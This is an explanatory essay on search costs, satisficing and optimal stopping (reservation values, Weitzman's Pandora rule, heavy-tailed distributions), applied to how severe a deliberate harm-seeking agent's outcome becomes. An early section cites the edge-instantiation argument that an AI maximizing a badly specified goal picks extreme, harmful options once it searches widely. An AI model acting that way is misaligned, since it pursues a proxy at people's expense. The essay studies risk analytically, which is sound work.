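# Search costs, satisficing and how extreme an optimizer's outcomes become

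## How close to the maximum does an optimizer get?

In decision theory, an optimizer is an agent that compares its available actions and takes the one that scores highest on whatever it cares about. Real agents seldom manage this, because finding and comparing options takes time, money and computation. Search theory covers how long a rational agent should keep looking when each look uses some of these resources. The theory of bounded rationality, which the American social scientist Herbert Simon developed in the 1940s and 1950s, describes how people and organisations choose when they cannot compare every option.

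Views differ on how much damage a person or an AI system would do if it tried to do as much as it could. On one view, the result would be close to the worst that agent could bring about, because optimizing means picking the extreme. On another, an agent that must spend resources to examine each option will usually stop well short of that. The disagreement matters in practice now that AI lets people examine far more options for the same money.

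An agent's *option set* is all the courses of action it could take, whether or not it has thought of them. *Severity* is the size of an outcome's effect, on whatever scale the agent cares about. *Shortfall* is the gap between the option the agent chooses and the best one in its option set, judged by the agent's own values. If the agent wants to cause harm, its best option is the worst one for everyone else. *Search cost* is what the agent gives up to find and evaluate one more option, measured in the same units as the outcome's value so that one can be subtracted from the other.

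### The argument for expecting the maximum

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent prefers more severe outcomes to less severe ones, without limit.
2. It considers its whole option set.
3. It can tell which option is best.
4. It can carry that option out.

If all the premises hold, the agent wants the most severe outcome, considers it, recognises it and brings it about, so the shortfall is zero. Mathematicians write this operation as arg max, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the simplest model of an optimizer that stands outside the world it acts on. If the premises hold only roughly, the outcome may still be close to the maximum, depending on how much the agent misses, which the premises don't specify.

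*Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that on many kinds of problem the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the solution space. It credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the explanation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, an agent that maximizes the number of smiling faces makes each face as tiny as possible, because nothing constrains their size and smaller faces leave room for more of them. The article adds that an agent may look ordinary while it can reach only ordinary options, then pick something extreme once it learns to search more widely. The article is about machines that do harm as a by-product of a badly specified goal, and its cases are thought experiments. But the point about wider search also applies to an agent that wants to do harm, so the conclusion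 that such an agent will choose something extreme depends heavily on the premise that it searches the whole option set.

### Outcomes that somebody chose

Suppose there are 1,000 options, one at each whole-number severity from 1 to 1,000. Nobody chooses the severity of an accident such as an earthquake, so it resembles a single random draw from these options. Its severity averages 500.5, and it is the worst option one time in a thousand. An agent that satisfies all four premises gets 1,000 every time.

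Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", on which programs must survive random faults, with "Satan's computer", a phrase from Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, on which an intelligent adversary tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved the problem of dividing a defender's limited budget among sites, assuming that each unit of spending reduces damage by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance concentrates the money where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads it to reduce damage at the most vulnerable site, because the adversary will attack there. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, attribute the difference to information, since a reasoning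 agent, unlike a tornado, can research its options before acting.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a theoretical measure of how much selection went into an outcome. It is calculated by dividing the total number of possible outcomes by the number that are at least as good as the one achieved, then taking the base-two logarithm. Achieving the best of 1,000 outcomes scores about 10 bits, and achieving a middle-ranked one scores about 1. Commenters objected that the measure doesn't account for how many trials the optimizer needed. Armstrong, in *How to measure optimisation power*, argued that it captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is, so an AI could find an enormously improbable solution that was barely better than what a human would have come up with.

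Armstrong's caveat matters for harm because the top-ranked outcome may not be extremely severe. Suppose the 1,000 severities follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) puts the expected largest of 1,000 such draws at about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or a severity of about 132. An optimizer that picks the most severe of the 1,000 outcomes therefore does about a third more damage, on average, than a random draw.

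Deaths from terrorist attacks, however, have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) examined a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006, including 9,101 that killed at least one person. These fatal attacks killed an average of 4.35 people, and the deadliest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. From 12 deaths upwards, the counts fit a power law, in which the frequency of an event falls as a fixed power of its size, here about 2.4. If the severities of 1,000 options followed a power law with that exponent throughout, the median for the highest of the 1,000 would be about 110 times the median for a single draw.

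The attacks in the same data were deliberate, but most of them killed few people. Their death counts follow a power law, as do the sizes of earthquakes, floods and forest fires, which nobody chose. If all the attackers had shared one option set and satisfied all four premises, their results would cluster near the maximum, but they don't. Each small group may have done nearly the worst it could with what it had, and the groups may have had very different means. Or most may never have wanted the maximum, or never looked for it. Death counts can't distinguish these explanations, but they show that a deliberate choice is not enough reason to expect the worst that anyone could do.

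### Simon's economic man

Economists had long worked with an agent much like the one in the four premises. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) called this agent "economic man" and described him as having clear and extensive knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences, and enough computational skill to work out which course of action will take him to the "highest attainable point on his preference scale". In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed what this model requires. The agent must know all the alternatives, and must know or be able to compute the consequences of each. It must also be certain how it values those consequences, now and in the future, and be able to compare them on one consistent scale, however different they are.

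Simon objected in 1955 that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people facing choices of any complexity do these computations, or could. He allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious, but saw no reason to assume it. He proposed separating the full set of alternatives from the subset that the agent actually considers, which may be far smaller. In the middle game of chess, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows something like 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried.

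Two positions are a small sample, and the limits Simon had in mind were mainly human ones, but a faster machine escapes them only partly. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's picture to present-day AI agents, which also work with limited information, computation and time. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of it, however fast it runs. The agent therefore has no general guarantee of reaching the maximum, though it may still come close or reach it. For example, it can pick the heaviest of ten stones without modelling the planet.

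### Why an agent stops short

An agent may fail to choose its best option because further searching would take too many resources, because it is satisfied with less, or because it cannot tell which option is best. Cheaper computing affects these three causes quite differently, though people tend to group them together as limited ability. An agent may also choose its best option but execute it badly, which makes the outcome less severe but does not count towards the shortfall.

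Search cost is the easiest to quantify. If each of the earlier 1,000 options, with severities from 1 to 1,000, costs 2 units to find and evaluate, then examining them all costs 2,000, twice what the best one is worth. Examining ten at random costs 20, and the best of the ten has an expected severity of 910. Examining 100 raises that to 991, and another 100 raises it to 996 at a further cost of 200. Stopping early is sensible here, and the shortfall is small because the severities are evenly spread and have a ceiling. With a heavy tail, the few options the agent never reached could be worth far more than everything it saw. The rational stopping point is where the expected gain from one more search equals its cost, which economists describe by a *reservation value*.

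Cheaper computing lets an optimizer search further before it stops, which brings it closer to the maximum, but only to the extent that computing accounts for the cost of the search. The economist George Stigler's standard example of search, which Simon mentions in the lecture, was buying a second-hand car. Software can read every advertisement in the country in a few seconds, but someone still has to go and test-drive the car.

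A *satisficing* agent, in Simon's term, takes the first option it finds that meets the level it treats as good enough. It would stop there even if searching further took no effort, so cheaper computing has no direct effect on the outcome it reaches. There may be an indirect effect, because Simon suggested that this level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If that is right, an agent whose searches suddenly become easier could gradually come to want more. Simon called his suggestion a "vague principle", and it concerns people's aspirations in general, so it may not hold for people who intend harm.

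An agent can also have plenty of options but be unable to rank them. Simon saw this in 1934–35 in Milwaukee, where the school board and the public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. The heads of the two bodies seemed to agree on their aims, yet they argued constantly about how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the return on the last dollar spent on each. They had no way to measure either return, and Simon concluded that this was why they did not do the calculation.

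*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if an agent's estimate is never wrong by more than ε for any option, the option it picks falls short of the true best by at most 2ε. The worst case arises when the agent overrates the option it picks by ε and underrates the best one by the same amount. On a scale of 100 with errors of at most 5, it loses at most 10. This condition is demanding because the limit on errors has to hold for every option, and errors that look small on tested cases may be much larger on the unusual ones that an extensive search finds.

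More computing helps with this problem when options can be evaluated by calculation, as in chess. When evaluating them requires running an experiment or waiting to see what happens, extra computing mostly produces more untested candidates. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck in scientific research, now that AI agents can propose hypotheses and design experiments.

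Several of these limits can hold at once, and removing one leaves the others in place. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) shows this exactly for model training, using a standard decomposition of the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three nonnegative parts. Approximation error arises because the best solution lies outside the range the model can represent, much as an agent's best option may be one it never considers. Estimation error comes from judging by a finite sample of data, which resembles being unable to tell which option is best. Optimization error arises because computing is limited or because developers deliberately stop training early, and it is the part most similar to search cost. Because the parts add up, unlimited computing time could reduce the optimization error to zero and the model would still fall short of the optimum by the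 sum of the other two. No part corresponds to an agent wanting only a limited amount, because a training objective, unlike a person, has no level that counts as enough.

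## When a rational searcher stops looking

Search cost has the most exact theory of all these limits. Mathematicians developed it for the problem of selling a house, in which offers arrive one at a time, each costs the seller something to obtain, and the seller must decide which to accept. Ferguson and Klass (2010), in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, credit four articles from 1960 and 1961 with introducing and solving the problem at almost the same time. Economists have since applied the theory to jobseekers, shoppers and research departments. It applies equally well to an agent that wants to do harm, with the severity of the harm in place of the price.

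### The reservation value

Suppose an agent has an option worth y. One more look costs c and turns up an option worth X. The agent doesn't know X in advance, but it knows how likely each value is. If X is higher than y, the agent switches and gains X − y. Otherwise, it keeps its current option and gains nothing. Its average gain over the possible values of X is therefore E[max(X − y, 0)].

The better the option already in hand, the smaller the average gain, because fewer of the possible values of X would beat it. At exactly one value, z, the average gain equals the cost of the look:

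c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

This z is the reservation value. The agent should stop searching once the best option it has found is worth more than z, because the expected gain from another look exceeds the search cost only while that option is worth less than z.

In the earlier example of 1,000 options that cost 2 each to examine, the reservation value is about 937. Roughly one option in 16 is worth more than that, so on average the agent examines about 16, spends about 32, and ends up with an option worth about 968. Examining all 1,000 would have raised that value by only about 32.

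The equation for z compares stopping now with taking exactly one more look. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, reaches the same equation while allowing any number of further looks. Let V be the expected result, after search costs, of searching in the best possible way. The agent incurs the search cost c, sees X, and then either takes X or carries on. Carrying on is worth V because the agent is back where it started. So V = E[max(X, V)] − c. Subtracting V from both sides and moving c across gives c = E[max(X − V, 0)], which is the equation for z, so V and z are the same number.

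The value z is therefore both the lowest value worth accepting and the value of the whole search after costs. The option the agent accepts is worth more than z on average, and the excess exactly equals the average total search cost. In the example, the agent gains only 937 on average after search costs, but its action has an average severity of 968, which is the figure that matters to anyone affected by it.

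The threshold also does not change however long the search has lasted. An agent that rejected an option once would therefore reject it again, so the same rule is best whether or not earlier options remain available.

### Pandora's rule

So far every look has been alike, but in practice some options are harder to check than others, and some offer only a small chance of a large reward. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this more general problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his model, a searcher called Pandora faces a row of closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost, its own delay before the contents become known, and its own distribution of rewards. Pandora may open as many boxes as she likes but can keep only one reward.

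Weitzman proved that Pandora can search optimally using one number per box, its reservation value, without comparing every possible order of opening and everything she might find. She calculates each box's reservation value from that box's cost, delay and distribution of rewards alone. She keeps opening the closed box with the highest reservation value until the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

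Weitzman's example is an organisation looking for a cheaper way to make a product. Technology alpha costs 15 to develop and would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Technology omega costs 20 and would save 240 with probability 0.2, and nothing otherwise. Alpha has the lower cost, the higher average saving (77.5 against 48), the better worst case and the smaller spread. The organisation should choose alpha if it could develop only one, but because it can develop both, one after the other, it should start with omega.

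*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) presents the example without the delays, which makes the reason easiest to see. Alpha's reservation value solves 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15, so it is 70. Omega's solves 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20, so it is 140. If the organisation starts with alpha, it will always go on to omega, because even a saving of 100 is below 140, and it will pay 35 for both. If it starts with omega and succeeds, it stops without paying for alpha, because 240 is above 70. Starting with omega therefore avoids alpha's cost of 15 one time in five, or 3 on average, which raises the expected result from 75 to 78.

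In Weitzman's own version, alpha takes one period and omega takes two, with interest at 10 per cent per period. Starting with omega is still better, with an expected result of 56.3 against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The example therefore shows which order is right, but the organisation would lose very little by choosing the wrong one.

Only the upper end of a distribution affects its reservation value. If alpha's poorer outcome were a saving of 0 instead of 55, its reservation value would still be 70, because only values above z enter the equation. The organisation would be worse off, with an expected result of 56 instead of 78, but it would open the boxes in the same order. Weitzman's explanation is that Pandora can open a box whenever she likes, so the only reason to open it now is that it might end the search, which a low reward can't do.

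Suppose a box costs c to open and contains a reward R with probability p, and otherwise nothing. Its reservation value is R − c/p. If two such boxes have the same expected profit, pR − c, the one less likely to contain its reward has the higher reservation value. Weitzman concluded that options with a low probability and a high payoff should be "prime candidates for early investigation". A rational agent looking for severe outcomes would therefore examine some of its most extreme ideas early, including ones that will probably fail. It would also become less choosy over time. Because it opens the boxes with the highest reservation values first, the highest value among those left keeps falling, and after a run of failures the agent accepts something it would have passed over at the start.

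This preference for long shots depends partly on how the agent values outcomes. Weitzman's Pandora counts a reward of 200 as twice as good as 100. Kohn and Shavell (1974), in *The Theory of Search*, found that agents who dislike risk stop sooner. For these agents, spreading out the possible rewards around the same average can raise or lower the stopping point. A spread that leaves their average satisfaction unchanged always raises the stopping point.

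### Higher stakes have the same effect as cheaper looks

Suppose every outcome becomes ten times as valuable to the agent while the cost of a look stays the same. The equation becomes c = E[max(10X − z, 0)]. Dividing both sides by ten gives c/10 = E[max(X − z/10, 0)], which is the original equation with a tenth of the cost and a reservation value of z/10. The agent therefore makes the same choices as one with the original stakes whose looks cost a tenth as much. For example, multiplying alpha's and omega's savings by ten gives reservation values of 970 and 2,300. Dividing their costs by ten instead gives values a tenth as large, 97 and 230.

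So only the ratio of search costs to stakes matters. If search costs fall a thousandfold, a casual troublemaker will search as far as a fanatic who cares a thousand times more about the outcome did before. Cheaper computing should change the behaviour of half-hearted searchers most visibly, since the most committed may already have been searching as hard as they could.

The equivalence fails when the agent runs out of money. Cutting the price of a look to a tenth lets the agent take ten times as many looks on the same budget, but caring ten times as much doesn't let it take any more. Weitzman's rule assumes that Pandora can afford to open every box worth opening. When she may open only some of them, the rule no longer gives the best order. For example, alpha is the better choice if she has only one attempt.

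### How the tail decides what cheaper search buys

When the cost of looking falls, how much better a rational agent does depends almost entirely on the shape of the distribution. The table compares a cost of 0.01 per look with a cost of 0.001 for four distributions. In the uniform distribution, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In the exponential, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks by the same proportion with each equal step up. The other two are Pareto distributions, the standard heavy-tailed kind, in which the chance of exceeding x is 1 divided by x raised to a fixed exponent. All four have averages between 0.5 and 2, so a single look yields roughly similar amounts.

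| Distribution of values | Formula for z | z at c = 0.01 | z at c = 0.001 | Average looks at c = 0.01 | Average looks at c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 − √(2c) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 7 | 22 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | log(1/c) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 3 | 1/√(2c) | 7.1 | 22 | 354 | 11,180 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 2 | 1/c | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

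The average number of looks depends on the chance that one look succeeds. With exponential values and a cost of 0.01 per look, the agent holds out for an option worth more than 4.6. One option in 100 meets that standard, so the agent needs 100 looks on average and spends a total of 1. When the cost falls to 0.001, it needs 1,000 looks and again spends 1, but its standard rises by only 50%.

With uniform values, the agent's total search cost falls from about 0.07 to 0.02 when the cost per look falls, because so little is left to find. With the Pareto distributions, it rises from 3.5 to 11 for exponent 3 and from 100 to 1,000 for exponent 2. A rational agent that believes its options are heavy-tailed therefore puts more into searching in total when each look costs less.

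These stopping points can be far below the best option. Suppose there are a million options, each with a value drawn independently from one of these distributions, and each look costs 0.01. With uniform values, the option the agent accepts is worth on average 93 per cent of the best of the million. With exponential values it is worth 39 per cent. With heavy-tailed Pareto values it is worth 8 per cent for exponent 3 and 11 per cent for exponent 2, so the outcome is on average only about a tenth as severe as it could be. In all four cases the agent is perfectly rational and can recognise the best option if it comes across it.

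A slightly heavier tail greatly raises the reservation value. Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 2.4 for how often terrorist attacks of each size occur, which corresponds to about 1.4 for the chance of exceeding a given size. With an exponent of 1.4, a minimum of 1 and a search cost of 0.01, the equation gives a reservation value of about 990,000, roughly 360 times the toll of the deadliest attack in their data. The data combine attacks by many groups, so the calculation can't predict how any one group would search. But it illustrates how unreliable a stopping point becomes when it depends on extending a fitted curve far beyond the evidence.

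When the exponent is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has an infinite mean and the equation has no solution. The average gain from one more look is infinite no matter how good the current option is, so it always exceeds the search cost. But an agent that always looks again keeps adding search costs and never takes an option. No stopping rule is best, because a higher threshold always does better than a lower one. Kohn and Shavell proved that a best policy does exist when there is an upper limit to how much the agent can value an outcome. The problem also goes away if there is a limit to how severe outcomes can be, because the mean is then finite.

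Exponent 2 is a borderline case of a different kind, with a finite mean but an infinite variance. The usual proofs that the reservation value gives the best rule require a finite variance. Ferguson and Klass showed that when the variance is infinite, there are always other stopping rules whose expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, so their expected result is undefined. They compared such rules by their running average over many repeated searches. Every rule either averages no more than z or has a running average that falls without limit, so the figures of 100 and 1,000 in the table are sound.

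### The best of K draws

Another way to study the same problem is to fix the number of looks and ask how good the best one will be. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) proves a theorem that covers almost any continuous distribution. After K independent draws, the probability that the next draw beats the best so far, multiplied by K, approaches a fixed distribution with an average of 1 as K grows. The chance of a new record after K draws is therefore about 1/K. Jones gives the example of temperatures in Palo Alto. If the climate is stable and days are independent, then after K days of measurements, the chance that today is the hottest yet is about 1/K.

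The best of K draws is roughly the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/K. For a Pareto distribution with exponent β, this value is K<sup>1/β</sup>. For an exponential distribution it is proportional to log K, and for a bell curve to the square root of log K. With a Pareto exponent of 2, ten times as many draws make the best one about 3.2 times as large. With an exponential distribution of mean 1, ten times as many draws add about 2.3 to the best, whether the searcher goes from 10 draws to 100 or from a million to ten million.

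In the table, a tenfold fall in search cost raised the Pareto threshold tenfold because the agent chooses how many looks to take, and it takes 100 times as many when the cost falls. An agent with a fixed budget can take only ten times as many, so it gets only a 3.2-fold improvement.

Economists took up this mathematics to explain technological progress. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, asked why industry employed far more researchers than forty years earlier while patenting had stayed roughly constant and productivity had kept growing. In Kortum's model, researchers draw new techniques from a probability distribution, and only a technique better than the best existing one earns a patent. As the best one improves, each further patent takes more draws, so a growing number of researchers produces a constant flow of patents. An earlier version, *A Model of Research,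 Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), adds that steady productivity growth requires each patent to be, on average, the same percentage improvement. Kortum proved that this requires the distribution of techniques to be Pareto.

Jones was uncomfortable assuming such a heavy tail and found another way to get steady growth. New ideas are often combinations of existing ones, like recipes. With N ingredients, each either in or out, there are 2<sup>N</sup> possible recipes, so twenty ingredients allow about a million and forty allow about a trillion. Since log K is then proportional to N, the number of draws grows fast enough to make up for the thin tail of an exponential distribution, and the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the distribution has a mean of 1, the best recipe is worth about 14 with twenty ingredients and about 28 with forty.

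Kortum's model implies a constant flow of patents, while Jones's implies a growing one. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fitted Kortum's model. By 2019 the number was 186,000, and the US patent office granted 390,000 in total. Changes in patent law may explain some of the increase, so Jones also looked at breakthrough patents, those that differed from earlier patents and influenced later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over about a century, though it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. Jones concludes that the evidence favours thin tails and many combinations, but accepts that no measure of innovation is very good. The evidence is indirect even for technology, and we can infer little from it about the tail of harmful options.

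Jones's model assumes that somebody evaluates all those recipes, and this assumption matters most for how far an agent gets. Jones acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that people can dismiss most combinations at a glance. The economist George Akerlof is said to have compared such combinations to "chicken ice cream". Jones also points out that chess grandmasters often find the best move even though the number of possible lines of play explodes. If bad combinations really take almost no effort to reject, a searcher can get through a vast number of them, and Jones's result holds.

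If each combination needs its own test at cost c, however, the number of combinations hardly matters. With exponential values and a cost of 0.01, the agent stops after about 100 tests on average, whether its ingredients allow a million recipes or a trillion. Extra ingredients add options without lowering the cost of examining any of them, so they increase the shortfall. Weitzman reached a similar conclusion in a 1998 growth model. As Jones describes it, that model had so many potential ideas that the only limit was people's capacity to process them.

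### What a finite maximum changes

Real option sets have a finite maximum because there are only so many people to harm and so much property to destroy. As the search cost approaches zero, the reservation value approaches that maximum and the shortfall vanishes. A perfectly rational agent with no search cost would find the worst thing it could do, as the argument for expecting the maximum supposes. It is still an open question how low the search cost must be before this matters in practice, and the answer varies enormously with the shape of the option set.

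Suppose values follow the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, but any draw above 10,000 counts as 10,000. At a cost of 0.01 per look, the option a rational agent accepts is worth 197 on average, or 2 per cent of the maximum. Cutting the cost to 0.001 raises the average to 17 per cent of the maximum. The next tenfold cut raises it to 75 per cent, and the one after that to 99 per cent. Somebody who saw only the first two results could therefore underestimate how close to the maximum two more tenfold cuts would bring the agent.

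With other distributions of value, the shortfall shrinks much more slowly as the search cost falls. When values are uniform, the average shortfall is √(c/2), so the cost has to fall to a quarter to halve it. The shortfall shrinks more slowly still when each option combines many adjustable quantities, because options close to the best on all of them at once are very rare. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) studies random search over d such quantities, or dimensions. Under its assumptions about the shape of the problem near the optimum, the expected gap between the best of K random draws and the optimum shrinks in proportion to K<sup>−2/d</sup>. Halving the gap therefore takes twice as many draws in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in twenty. A rational agent searching at random in twenty dimensions would narrow its shortfall by only about a fifth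 if the cost of each look fell to a tenth.

Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, give a formula for how many random draws it takes to land close to the best point. To have a 90 per cent chance of coming within 0.1 of it, in a space where each dimension runs from 0 to 1, a searcher needs about 550 draws in three dimensions and about 9 billion in ten. They show that the formula greatly underestimates the draws needed in high dimensions, because it assumes that the target region lies entirely inside the space. Much of the region usually extends past the edges, which leaves a smaller target to hit.

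These figures apply to a searcher that learns nothing from one draw to the next. Noonan and Zhigljavsky treat random sampling as only the exploratory part of a search, and in most practical methods the searcher also uses earlier results to decide where to look next. Someone tuning a recipe, for example, changes one ingredient and tastes the result instead of starting again with a random list. A searcher needs far fewer looks than these figures suggest when small improvements lead towards the best option, but random search may be close to the best anyone can do when good options are scattered with nothing to connect them.

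Imperfect evaluation slows a search but doesn't necessarily change its result. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026) proves that a random searcher that measures each value with random error will still eventually reach the true optimum if it averages repeated measurements.

### What the model takes for granted

Weitzman listed what the model leaves out and wrote that many of its assumptions were unrealistic. The four most important are that the values in different boxes are independent, that Pandora knows their distributions, that opening a box reveals its value exactly, and that she opens one box at a time. Weitzman warned that the simple rule depends on such assumptions more than one might expect.

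Agents seldom know the distribution in advance, which gives them an additional reason to look, because they learn from each option what else may be available. Kohn and Shavell proved that the stopping point is then at least as high as it would be with a known distribution. Their example shows that it can be rational to accept a worse option but reject a better one. An agent believes that its options are either all worth 1, or almost all worth 3 with a rare one worth 2. If the first option it finds is worth 1, it stops, because all the others will be the same. If the first is worth 2, it keeps looking, because the next is almost certain to be worth 3.

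Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, built a stopping rule for language models. A common way to get a better answer from a model is best-of-n, which generates a fixed number of answers, scores each with a second model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Kalayci and colleagues treated each answer as a box that takes some computing time to open. Their program starts with a deliberately optimistic estimate of the reservation value, revises it with each new score, and stops once the best score exceeds it. On two standard datasets it matched best-of-n while generating 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers. They also proved that when scores follow an exponential distribution, a searcher who doesn't know its mean loses little more than the value of one average answer, apart from logarithmic factors. Not knowing the distribution therefore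 seems to be a fairly mild handicap, at least when the searcher can look many times and knows roughly what kind of distribution to expect.

Independence matters more because, when values are related, opening one box also reveals something about the others. Weitzman expected the best strategy to become very complicated in that case. The search may also never end, whereas in Weitzman's model it always stops in finite time. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) considers research projects so varied that a rational agent never examines all of them, and allows for the possibility that none can succeed. The best policy may then be to search forever.

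The calculation also changes when evaluations contain errors, when several searchers work at once, or when a look could itself end the search. It changes, too, when thinking about where to look has a cost, which the model treats as zero.

Pandora must also open a box before she can take what is inside, whereas real agents often commit to something they haven't examined. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) addresses this for the problem of choosing which of several AI models should answer a query, when estimating how well each would do also takes resources. One of its methods allows picking a model without an estimate, at the risk that it does worse than expected. Beyhaghi and Cai report that allowing unexamined choices makes the exact best plan hard to compute, though efficient methods can get very close to it.

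Other changes leave Weitzman's rule nearly intact. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a 2016 result by Kleinberg and colleagues for boxes that Pandora inspects in stages, paying a little and learning a little more at each stage. Each box's reservation value changes as the inspection proceeds, and she always continues with the box whose value is currently highest. An agent can therefore run a cheap computer check on many options and pay for a physical test only of the few that still look best.

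## When thinking itself is the cost

Weitzman's Pandora pays to open boxes, but she works out which one to open next without effort. In many decisions, working out what to do takes more effort than anything else. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) opens with a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The standard theory of rational choice requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory requires the person to compute it, even if the prize isn't worth the effort.

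In a similar example from Lipman, an agent can take $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number and lacks only the result of a calculation. Lipman treats this like any other uncertainty. Until the agent does the calculation, it considers both answers possible, although one is logically impossible, so doing the calculation is much like opening a box.

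A single decision can involve both search costs and the effort of thinking. Stigler's theory of shopping counts the time spent visiting shops and learning their prices. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) adds the effort of thinking about what the shopper has found. That effort is small for someone who just compares prices and large for someone who imagines every situation in which each product might be useful.

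### The value of a computation

An agent can decide whether to do a computation by weighing its cost against how much it may improve the decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the usual definition of the *value of a computation*, which comes from Russell and Eric Wefald. This value is the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts.

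Suppose the agent facing the gamble thinks the number has a 50% chance of being prime. Without the calculation, both choices are worth $100 on average. With it, the agent collects $200 half the time and takes the $100 otherwise, for an average of $150, so the calculation is worth doing if it costs less than $50. In fact, only about one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime, and an agent that knows this will take the gamble anyway. A computation has value only if it might change what the agent does, and this one would prevent a $100 mistake so rarely that it is worth only about 9 cents.

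Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, proved a limit on how much thinking can be worthwhile. If each computation costs c, the average number N that an optimal agent performs satisfies

E[N] ≤ (E[max U] − max E[U]) / c

Here E[max U] is what the agent would get on average if it knew the true value U of every option, and max E[U] is what it expects from the option that looks best now. The difference is the expected shortfall from acting immediately. If that shortfall is 50 and each computation costs 1, the agent performs at most 50 computations on average. If the cost falls to 0.1, the limit rises to 500.

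In a particular case, the agent may run far more simulations than it does on average. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, though the agent doesn't know which. Each simulation of the second option yields a success or a failure. Whenever the successes and failures are equal in number, the agent knows no more than it did at the start, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too. If ties keep recurring, the total cost of a rational agent's simulations may exceed the value of the decision.

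When all of Pandora's boxes are alike, she can find the best rule by comparing stopping now with taking one more look. That shortcut often fails for computations, because changing the agent's mind may take several. Suppose a familiar option succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and an alternative has succeeded in four simulations out of eight. If the agent began with no idea how good the alternative was, it now estimates the alternative's chance of success at 50 per cent. One more success would raise that estimate to only 55 per cent, so no single simulation can change the choice, but three successes in a row would raise it to 62 per cent. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore stop. Hay and colleagues proved that such an agent never keeps computing when an optimal one would stop, but it tends to stop too early.

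Weitzman's method of giving each box its own number fails too, because the best option to evaluate first depends on all the options together. In another example from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability, and working out the true value of either reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the agent also has a fallback worth 0, it should evaluate A first. If the fallback is worth 1, it should start with B, because it can now take the fallback if B turns out to be worth only 0.25.

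### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the decision it is meant to help with. They propose that designers look for the best program instead. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does at least as well, on average over the environments it will face, as any other program its machine could run. In symbols, its program l maximizes V(l, M, E), the expected value that l achieves on machine M in environments E.

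A chess program could find the right move by following every line of play to the end, but this might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, and the program would lose on the clock. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results against human grandmasters under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal even if it often plays bad moves. A bounded-optimal program can therefore fall short of perfect play by any amount, depending on how good the machine is.

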